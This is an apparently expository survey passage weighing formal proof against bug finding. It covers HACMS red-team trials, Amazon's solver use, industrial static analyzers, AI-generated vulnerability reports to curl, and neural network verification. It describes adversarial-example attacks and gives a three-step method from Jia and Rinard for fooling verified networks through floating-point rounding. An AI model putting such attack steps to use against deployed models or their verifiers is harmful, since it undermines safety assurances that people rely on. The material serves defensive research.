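DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) had human attackers try to break into partly verified vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. At the start, professional testers had six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and took over the quadcopter in flight.

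Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with code written in languages that rule out memory errors, and proved that it would discard any message without valid credentials. The testers had another six weeks and could not break in.

In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide the vehicle's mission computer into compartments. The kernel's proof shows that software in one compartment cannot alter another's data without permission. One compartment held the critical code, and another ran Linux and a camera application, both unverified. The testers received full administrator access to the Linux compartment. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not affect the flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar test on the helicopter in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software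 and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems without endangering the aircraft.

Bug hunting would struggle to match this benefit. Everyone involved expected Linux to have vulnerabilities, and finding them one at a time might never have ended. A proof about some 10,000 lines of kernel code limited the damage any one vulnerability could do.

However, the trials don't show how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the redesign added authentication, safer languages and compartments at the same time. The testers did not attack the same design on an unverified kernel for comparison. Physical attacks were out of scope, and the developers had no overall proof that the vehicles were secure. The program also relied on search. The testers found numerous vulnerabilities along the way, and the researchers used their reports to improve the next version.

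Later results are encouraging but have the same limitation. Air Force Magazine reports that DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to break into a HACMS system, and no one succeeded. According to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, DARPA looked back ten years in 2023 and chose HACMS as its most impactful program.

### A billion queries a day

Amazon's cloud customers store files in "buckets" and write policies that control who can use them. The policy grants a request if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. Because the rules interact, checking them one at a time isn't enough. A tool called Zelkova turns the whole policy into a formula for SMT solvers:

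```
     allowed(r)     (the policy grants request r)
and  public(r)      (r is a request from the general public)
```

If the formula is satisfiable, the bucket is open to the public. If it is unsatisfiable, Zelkova has proved that no public request can get in (All Things Distributed, *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, 2019).

Amazon's storage service can use the solvers' answer to decide whether to block public access. If the solvers run out of time, the service must treat the bucket as public, which can lock customers out of their own data. When a solver timed out in SAGE, Microsoft lost one possible test, but here the customer needs the proof. Amazon therefore runs several solvers on each query and takes the first answer. It has kept an old version of one solver alongside its successor because the new version was slower on some queries.

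Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that several Amazon services together call one solver, cvc5, about a billion times a day. SAtRes' *Visiting Armin Biere and Robert Jones* (2026) gives the same figure for queries about access to storage buckets. At that rate, Amazon needs about ten days to match the 10 billion constraints that SAGE had processed by 2020.

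That volume alone doesn't refute the claim that bug finding is the largest use of these engines. One question from a customer can take many calls. To list everyone who has access to a bucket, for example, Amazon's software divides the possible requests into groups and queries the solver about each. Some answers reveal a policy more open than its author intended, which is a bug. The calls also serve other purposes. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* includes large queries about code and hardware in a similar total, and Amazon has begun to use cvc5 to generate tests.

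None of these totals separates proofs from counterexamples, and even that split would not show which are more useful. In the SAGE run on an Office application, 89% of the solver's answers were "unsatisfiable", yet the only purpose was to find bugs. How people use each answer is more informative. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes checks that stop a policy from being deployed if it fails to meet a company's security standard, so a proof allows the customer to go ahead. This refutes the stronger claim that the engines are useful only for finding bugs. Policy checks might also be the largest use by number of queries, but that number is a poor measure of how much harm each use prevents.

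Policies are unusually easy to prove things about. They have no loops, most queries take seconds or less, and Amazon's experts can write a specification once for millions of customers.

### Bugs that nobody counts

A bug finder produces a list of bugs, but nobody can list the bugs that a proof prevented. CompCert's advantage is visible only because Yang and colleagues ran the same kind of tests on ten other compilers. Without such a comparison, a successfully verified program looks much like one that never had serious bugs.

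Bug counts can also exaggerate the value of search, as Mayhem's 1,200 reports did. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs (2019)* describes a dispute over whether the compiler bugs that fuzzers find matter. Some researchers treat any bug that makes a compiler produce wrong code as severe, while others doubt that the ones fuzzers find are worth fixing, since ordinary testing and heavy use may reveal the serious ones anyway. Published work probably exaggerates the value of proof too, because teams that abandon a verification project have little reason to write about it.

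Writing a specification can expose bugs before anyone runs a prover. Someone who specifies a queue has to decide what happens when it is full and two requests arrive together. If the design doesn't cover that case, they have found a bug. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar with IronFleet's specification. They combined it with the specification of a simple counter and proved that one request could leave the counter at any value, which confirmed that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicates. Teams rarely report how many bugs they find this way, so it is hard to say how much of a proof project's benefit comes from the proof.

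### Dijkstra's objection

The main objection to preferring search is Dijkstra's point that testing never shows the absence of bugs. Fixing the bugs behind a thousand counterexamples does not prove that the program works.

One reply is that a long run of successful random tests is good statistical evidence that failures are rare. If a program fails on a fraction p of the requests it receives, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% if p is more than about 3/n.

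How rare failures need to be depends on the system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rebuilt the engine that authorizes requests to its services. The engine handles a billion calls a second. AWS engineers proved the new version correct and checked it against quadrillions of real authorizations. A quadrillion successful tests would put p below about 3 in 10^15. At a billion calls a second, that still allows a wrong decision roughly every four days. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble past ones, and an attacker can send requests that don't. So the objection is strongest for systems that run at great scale or face attackers.

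Another reply is that a proof is only as good as its model and specification. Csmith and Fonseca's toolkit found bugs outside what the proofs covered. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi makes Dijkstra's point that testing "can only check specific scenarios", but still calls testing essential. Amazon's proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and its engineers use tests for the parts of the system they have not yet verified.

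## Do tools get adopted because the bugs they find are visible?

Companies might prefer bug finders because fixing bugs is worth more to them than knowing that a program is correct, or because a list of bugs is easier to show a manager than a proof. If visibility is the real reason, companies may be investing too little in proving programs correct.

If companies buy bug finders for their value, we should expect them to welcome any upgrade that finds more bugs and to worry about the bugs the tools miss. If they buy them because the bugs found are visible, we should expect them to ignore missed bugs and resist any upgrade that makes their numbers look worse.

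The visibility of the bugs SAGE found and the value of finding them could each explain why Microsoft's product groups adopted it. Nobody required the groups to use it, and Bounimova and colleagues say they gained the groups' trust over several years by consistently finding security-critical bugs that competing fuzzers had missed. Those bugs were both easy to show to a manager and costly. Cases where the bugs have only one of these properties are more informative.

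### How buyers judged Coverity's reports

Coverity sold a static analyzer, a tool that looks for bugs in source code without running it. The tool began as university research, went on sale in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes what the company learned from its customers. A sale usually began with a trial, in which a Coverity engineer ran the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code in the morning and that afternoon explained the results to the people who had written the code.

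Some developers denied that real bugs were bugs. One wrongly insisted that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. Another defended code that used a block of memory after releasing it, arguing that the program had not requested any new memory in between. Others agreed that their program would crash but were unconcerned, because a customer would call if it did. Developers also commonly marked reports as false because they didn't understand them.

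For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors because the errors, though fairly easy to find, were hard to explain. It also found that people ignored the tool, including its correct reports, when more than about 30% of reports were false, and that the first few reports mattered most.

A sound analyzer must report every violation it cannot rule out. Coverity's tool was unsound from its research days, so it could skip code that caused too many false alarms. No customer had rejected a sound version, but the 30% threshold suggests that a noisy one would have fared badly. Sophisticated reasoning did survive in the part of the product that suppressed false alarms, where users never had to follow it because it only removed reports.

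Upgrades give the best evidence that the visibility of bugs affects adoption. At one company, the tool reported about 2,400 errors, and developers fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then installed a newer version, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, both because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so much. Because of this problem, some companies never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade just before a release, when finding more bugs would have helped most.

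Part of this behavior is sensible. Changing code that has worked for years can break it, so many companies fixed only new bugs and left the old ones alone. But that doesn't explain why they would avoid looking for bugs.

Buyers mostly ignored missed bugs, but some planted bugs before the trial to see whether the tool would find them, and many checked whether it found bugs that had hurt them in the past. The easiest sale came when the tool found a bug that had badly hurt the team the week before. These buyers cared about harm, but they judged the tool by the harm they remembered. Coverity didn't sell proofs, so its experience can't show how many buyers would have paid for them.

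### The same analysis at a different time

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how developers' response to INFER, Facebook's static analyzer, changed. At first, INFER ran every night on the company's whole Android codebase. Its team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives.

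The team then ran INFER on each code change and posted its findings as comments during code review. Developers fixed more than 70% of them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) states that the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same both times.

Visibility doesn't explain the jump, because developers could see the bugs in both cases. They said that acting on a nightly report meant dropping their current work and recalling a different problem, and that the report often went to someone it wasn't relevant to. During code review, the author of the change was already thinking about that code. So the effort needed to act on a report seems to have mattered a great deal. But the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly reports covered existing code, where a bug that has caused no trouble may be less worth fixing than a new one.

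Facebook also measured how serious the bugs were. Its analyzer Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws in more than 100 million lines of code behind the website. It detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs Facebook found, more than either manual reviews or rewards for outside researchers. Facebook also counted about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't. These figures are much better evidence of value than a raw bug count. However, *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world*, a blog post summarizing a study at Google, says very few of the bugs there were serious or caused problems in production, because code review and tests had already filtered the code.

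A Facebook team set out to build a tool that would prove programs had no data races, which occur when two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. The team planned to launch the tool in a year, but Android engineers were about to make the app's News Feed multithreaded and needed help sooner. The team gave up on proving the absence of races and built a bug finder, RacerD. It did prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealized version of RacerD raises no false alarms, whereas a sound verifier guarantees that no bugs are missed.

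RacerD led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018, but the Android engineers also needed enough confidence to change the app's architecture. A bug finder could give them enough assurance in time. One engineer said the change "would not have been tenable" without INFER, of which RacerD is a part. In that year, nobody observed an Android race that RacerD had missed, apart from three misses caused by faults in the tool.

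### Making a clean result mean something

Nobody can count the failures a proof prevents, and a clean result looks the same whether the tool checked everything or nothing. A bug made an early version of Coverity's analyzer ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. When the tool found nothing in a large new system, its developers would assume they had set it up wrong. That is a reasonable check on a bug finder but not on a proof, where finding no violation is the goal.

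A vacuity check is one remedy. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every network packet fits in a buffer, and packets are between 64 and 1,500 bytes long. The engineer types 15 instead of 1,500:

```
     64 ≤ length  and  length ≤ 15       (what the proof may assume)
and  not (the packet fits in the buffer)
```

No length satisfies the first line of the formula, so the formula is unsatisfiable for a buffer of any size, and the tool reports a proof. A vacuity check sends only that line to the solver. If the line is unsatisfiable by itself, the proof is vacuous. Similarly, if the specification is "every request gets a reply", the tool should also find a run in which a request arrives. The engineer can inspect that run, which is more convincing than being told only that the property was proved.

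A specification can pass this check and still be too weak, so engineers also plant bugs. One such test exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification.

Planted bugs can also help estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose a team plants 50 bugs, and a tool finds 40 of them along with 12 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the tool has found about 80% of them:

```
estimated real bugs  =  12 / (40 / 50)  =  15
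```

About three real bugs remain, if they are as easy to find as planted ones. That assumption is weak, because the real bugs left in a well-tested program may be much harder to find.

Proof certificates guard against a faulty solver, but not against a wrong specification. A red-team trial, like the attacks on DARPA's helicopter, can expose wrong assumptions about the whole system, and people who can't read a proof can understand the result. But the trial shows only what those attackers could do in the time they had.

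### Buyers who require evidence of absence

Some buyers and regulators won't accept a list of fixed bugs as sufficient evidence that software works. In civil aviation, manufacturers usually follow the DO-178C standard to get software certified, and must show that they have verified the software against its requirements. A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets them use proofs in place of some tests. A manager can see the value of such a proof because it replaces testing the company would otherwise have to pay for. Intel had a similar reason to prove its execution cluster correct.

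The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven levels of assurance, and governments and other buyers can ask for a particular level. The highest level requires a formal specification and a proof that the high-level design matches it, but not a proof of the code. A standard like this creates demand only for the proofs it requires.

Certification can also slow improvement. Bessey and colleagues found makers of safety-critical software using decades-old compilers because changing compilers often required expensive recertification. Companies in these markets will pay for assurance when someone with authority asks for it, which is evidence that proof has value to some of them. But this doesn't show that the proofs prevent more failures than the tests they replace.

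### When bugs become cheap

Language models have made bugs much easier to find, and the maintainers of curl have documented the effects in detail. curl is a program and library for transferring data, with billions of installations. From April 2019, the project paid outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,200 each.

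In earlier years, more than 15% of the vulnerability reports submitted to curl were real. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, and by the middle of that year about a fifth of submissions were "AI slop", polished reports of problems that didn't exist. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. curl ended its rewards on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

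The made-up reports had practically stopped by spring, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), but accurate ones took their place. According to his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, a new report arrived every 20 hours on average in April (April 18, 2026 issue), and about ten arrived each day for several days in October (October 24 issue).

The maintainers tried several ways of coping. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Paying customers still had support during the break, but no new ones signed up, so companies that use curl apparently weren't very worried. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that the project would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public from October 26. This would let more people help, but attackers would also learn of the flaws sooner.

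curl couldn't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities. If it refuses to give a real one an official identifier, called a CVE, the reporter can appeal and another organization will assign it. Everyone who uses curl may then have to respond, even if the flaw is very unlikely to affect them. Here visibility creates work out of proportion to the value of the bug.

In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts, which can be set beside those on the first 477 submissions to the rewards program:

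| | First 477 submissions, from 2019 | Anthropic's 45 reports, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 15% | 11% |
| Ordinary bugs | 19% | 80% |
| Neither | 65% | 9% |

The scanner was much better at finding real bugs, but few of them mattered. The maintainers rated all five confirmed vulnerabilities as low severity. They had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the percentages in the first row aren't fully comparable. Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, and wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

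Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), list the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects that also receive large numbers of these reports. They quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of an engineer's time for each finding came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not including any fixes.

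The maintainers still value bug reports that come with help. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, praises a security company whose engineers used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities and also contributed dozens of changes to curl's code. As at Facebook, the response depended heavily on how much work a report left for the recipient. Some reports are also too serious to ignore. In October, curl's maintainers fixed a memory error that could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer, though only if the victim had "a long series of bad luck".

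One might expect all this to raise interest in proof, because a list of bugs doesn't show how many remain. In May 2026, Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one vulnerability in curl. The following month, according to AISLE (2026), the company behind the audit, a new curl release came with 18.

curl has nevertheless responded with more searching and more helpers. Stenberg's slides list more than two dozen ways in which the project protects its code, including fuzzing, static analysis and audits, but not formal proof. One project can't show how demand has changed elsewhere. But the people who would have to write curl's specifications are the same people who are sorting its bug reports, so the flood leaves them less time to attempt a proof.

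## Do neural network verifiers serve mainly to prove robustness or to find attacks?

Researchers who verify neural networks have mostly used a one-line specification, whereas curl's maintainers would have to write a long one before anyone could prove curl correct. Their specification requires that a small change to the input not change the network's answer. Many image classifiers violate it. An attacker can alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice and get a confident wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

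For an image x and a limit ε on the change to each pixel, the query is:

```
     every pixel of x' is within ε of the same pixel of x
and  for x', some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one
```

If the formula is satisfiable, the solution x' is an adversarial example, and if it is unsatisfiable, the network is robust around x. Either result covers one image and one ε, so checking a test set of 10,000 images takes 10,000 queries. A verifier is complete if it settles every such query, given enough time.

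### One case split per unit

Each unit in a network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds up the results. In the simplest networks, it then applies the function ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU is an "if" with two branches. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, which solvers handle easily. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of signs, so path explosion occurs here too.

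Two units are enough to show how verifiers deal with this. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
```

The crudest method tracks only the range of each number. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This is true but too loose to prove "y ≤ 1.5", because it ignores the fact that both units can't output 1 at once. Splitting on the sign of x fixes that:

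```
x ≥ 0:   y = x + 0,    so y ≤ 1
x ≤ 0:   y = 0 + (−x), so y ≤ 1
```

Together the two cases prove "y ≤ 1.5". They also refute "y ≤ 0.9", because y reaches 1 at x = 1.

Three families of tools avoid splitting on every unit:

- SMT solving: *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, added ReLUs to a solver for linear arithmetic. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets a ReLU's output temporarily disagree with its input and repairs such disagreements as it goes. It splits a unit only if it has to. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 prototype networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle.
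- Mixed-integer programming: Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU a switch, a, that must be 0 or 1. For the first unit above, the constraints are y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x, y1 ≤ a and y1 ≤ x + 1 − a. With a = 0 they force y1 to be 0, and with a = 1 they force it to equal x. If the tool can show beforehand that a unit's input never changes sign, the unit needs no switch. On one task this method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.
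- Branch and bound: α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier today, encloses each ReLU whose sign is uncertain between two straight lines. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so the tool proves y ≤ 1 without a split. For the lower lines it can choose the slopes, and it tunes these (the α in its name) to tighten the result. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true function accumulate. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits a unit, carries the new sign condition into the bounds (the β), and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

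### Why verifiers attack first

Bounds can never rule out a case that contains a counterexample, so a tool that used only bounds would keep splitting that case until it had isolated the counterexample. A gradient attack usually finds one much faster. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the limits and calculates which small change would bring the network closest to a wrong answer. It makes that change, moves back inside the limits if it has left them, and repeats.

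For "y ≤ 0.9", an attack that starts at x = 0.2 increases x to 1 because y grows with x, and finds a counterexample there, where y = 1. For "y ≤ 1.5", the attack also ends at x = 1, but y = 1 is within the limit. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the limit always holds, so the verifier must then use bounds and, if necessary, splits. This order resembles Driller's, which runs a fast search first and uses slower reasoning for whatever remains.

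### What the attack leaves for the verifier

Results from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, show how much each stage contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, which α,β-CROWN won. Kaulen also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD, then tries straight-line bounds, and never splits the problem.

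| | Properties proved | Properties refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. On 200 problems about ResNets, a common type of image classifier, both tools found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. This is partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that simple bounds could verify. The 85% probably understates what attacks that take little compute can do, because more than half of the 175-counterexample gap between the tools comes from six benchmarks on which SuperSimple recorded no results at all. On one of these, a tool that mainly samples and optimizes found every counterexample.

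A full verifier mainly adds proofs of robustness to what a gradient attack can already find. Symbolic execution, by contrast, had few comparable proofs to offer when fuzzers took over most of the search for bugs.

As in the hardware competition, the overall ratio of proofs to refutations depends on the choice of problems. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 662 of the winner's 1,182 refutations. It covers filters that detect, for example, when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, on a box of lists that surrounds variants of one sentence. The box can also contain lists that no sentence produces, so some of these counterexamples may not match anything a user could type.

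The networks in the main track range from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties submitted for it. Some of those properties allow changes to only a few pixels. Difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many ReLUs could change sign within the permitted range.

### How close do attacks come to the worst case?

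When an attack fails on an image, the image may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak. This uncertainty has misled researchers, and Tjeng and colleagues point to several published defenses that resisted the attacks of their day but failed against newer ones. To measure how often an attack misses a vulnerable image, they ran both PGD and their complete verifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The table covers four networks of the same design, each trained to resist changes in pixel brightness of a given size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

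| Permitted change, ε | Wrong with no change | Wrong under PGD | Wrong in the true worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack gave a better quick estimate of the error than the best earlier proof method did. The attack came within 27 images of the true error count, while the proof method's upper bound of 5.82% was 144 images too high.

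PGD looks weaker if we exclude images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Among the remaining images that had an adversarial example, it failed to find one for 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that it failed most often when the nearest adversarial example was close to the perturbation limit, probably because few starting points lead there. They noted that someone could exploit this by training a network to look robust to PGD when it isn't. More random starts would have narrowed the gap, but measuring the gap requires the exact answer. Complete verifiers provide that answer, so they are useful for benchmarking attacks even to people who never need a proof.

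Checking all 10,000 images took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor. This was feasible because of how the network had been trained. Only about 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs could change sign per image at ε = 0.1, and the solver didn't have to branch for more than 95% of images. A network with the same design, trained on adversarial examples instead, took nearly 40 times as long per image, and the verifier couldn't settle every case.

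Since then, both the tools and the training methods have improved. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Tjeng and colleagues proved that a network would classify 49.8% of test images correctly even if each color value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figure was 22.4%. Networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition reach 66.0% for 2 steps and 35.5% for 8.

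These gains still come with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. The same two networks classify only 84% and 57% of them correctly, well below what ordinary networks achieve. Exact answers have also become harder to get. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about six such networks, and it left 2,994 unsettled, including 14% of the queries about one network.

Memory also limits verification. Standard tools need all of a network's weights and bounds to fit on one graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The paper adapts α,β-CROWN to run across several processors, using methods that AI developers already use to train large models.

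### Attacks on verified networks

The proof of binary search missed a bug because it assumed integers could be arbitrarily large. Neural network verifiers have the same problem with fractions. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Most verifiers ignore this rounding, and their own calculations also introduce rounding errors.

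Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just reports that the network is robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the label.
3. Adjust the pixels at random by about two ten-millionths, without exceeding ε, until rounding errors tip the network into a wrong answer.

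Searches using 64 images on each of five standard ways of running the network found adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases. The verifier had "proved" that none of these examples could exist. Each implementation needed its own search because the five round differently.

The incomplete verifier CROWN was safer here because its bounds are loose. It proved the network robust on 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but on none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard had to design their own network to get a false proof from CROWN. The network has a unit that is always off in exact arithmetic, but by so little that rounding can switch it on.

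An attacker who only wants one wrong label gains little from this method, because it needs an image at the very edge of what the verifier accepts. The danger is greater when a company accepts an untrusted network because a verifier has approved it. Jia and Rinard point out that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary is not a guaranteed fix, since the network's designer can magnify its rounding errors. It is more reliable to include rounding in the bounds, which ties the proof to one way of running the network, or to use coarser numbers that leave no rounding error.

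Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to find because when no attack succeeds, nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to have adversarial examples that PGD does not find. If a verifier reports a proof of robustness where such an example exists, it must be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.

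The 2026 competition included a later version of this benchmark, one case where the best verifiers were clearly better at finding attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and SuperSimple found none. But the benchmark's designers deliberately hid those counterexamples from PGD, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary networks.

### Proofs that another program can check

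The competition's organizers check a counterexample by running the network on the submitted input in a fixed version of a standard program. The input must lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output also violates the property exactly, any tool that reported a proof of that property loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still scores, but tools that reported a proof aren't penalized. Earlier rules also allowed a tolerance on inputs, so two contradictory answers could both be counted as correct.

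Proofs get no comparable check, and in practice a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On two small image networks, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had excluded images on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, and they warn that the remaining images may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's lead could be a real advance or a bug, and the tool had 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks.

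Vibecheck, the runner-up, makes independent checks seem more urgent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It had no incorrect results and its score was 97% of α,β-CROWN's, but because it was written so quickly, users have little reason beyond that record to trust its proofs.

One remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that records each case split and ends in a short calculation for each case. For the two-unit network and the property "y ≤ 1.5", the tree has one split and two leaves:

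```
x ≥ 0:   y = x,   x ≤ 1,   y > 1.5    adding these up gives 1.5 < 1
x ≤ 0:   y = −x,  −x ≤ 1,  y > 1.5    adding these up gives 1.5 < 1
```

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that each sum is impossible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for this approach because a checker can be simple enough to verify directly, while verifiers are too complex. Researchers have since built a checker that is proved correct, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the first of its kind for neural networks.

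But certificates can be very large. The tree grows with the number of splits, which *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes could be exponential in the number of units. A certificate about exact arithmetic also doesn't cover a network that rounds, so it would not have prevented Jia and Rinard's attack. SAT competitions already require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe the same requirement for neural networks as a longer-term goal.

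### Small controllers

The case for proof is strongest for small networks that control machines. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a property can cover a whole region of possible encounters rather than tiny changes to one photograph. When researchers first checked these properties, individual runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 and refuting 47.

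Neural network verifiers are useful both for proving robustness and for finding attacks. Complete verifiers can also check neural certificates, which are networks used as evidence that a controller is safe.

The competition measures what verifiers can do, not how many companies rely on them, so demand is harder to gauge. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much life is left in aircraft parts, because aviation authorities will want strong evidence before they approve such software. This shows that a manufacturer is interested, but not that any authority has accepted a proof in place of tests.

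### The distance to language models

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The two transformers in the main track that classify photographs have at most 76,000 parameters each, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

Larger computers alone would not close this gap, because it isn't clear what the verifier should check. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to every pixel. Covering all prompts up to some length is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to try about as many prompts as there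 are. It concludes that verification needs sets of prompts whose structure a formula can describe.

Researchers who want to verify larger models usually give up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that exact verification is NP-hard, so current tools compute an enclosure, a region that contains every output the network could produce for a given set of inputs. If the enclosure contains no unsafe outputs, the model is safe for those inputs. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", and the user gets no attack to examine. As networks grow, bound-based verifiers therefore lose the ability to find failures before they lose the ability to prove there are none, though their proofs also become weaker.

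*BEAVER* (2025) addresses a narrower question, how likely a model is to give an answer that meets a requirement for one prompt. The tool starts with bounds of 0 and 1 and explores possible answers. It adds the probability of each acceptable answer to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of each unacceptable one from the upper bound. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.6 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.1, the true probability lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Even an unfinished run proves correct bounds. But each run covers only one prompt, so it doesn't rule out attacks that use other prompts.

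## How would a guaranteed-safe AI toolkit be used as a test harness?

A neural network verifier checks a network's outputs, but the harm an output does usually depends on what happens next. A command to brake gently is safe on an empty road but may cause a crash in traffic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes checking AI systems by their effects. Its design combines a world model of the system's surroundings, a safety specification written in the world model's terms, and a verifier. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof that others can audit.

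For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the shape of the road. The specification would be a "rulebook" that ranks the rules of safe driving. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as its behavior passes the verifier.

An engineer could also use the three parts as a test harness, which is software that runs a system under many conditions and reports the failures.

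### Eleven levels of verifier

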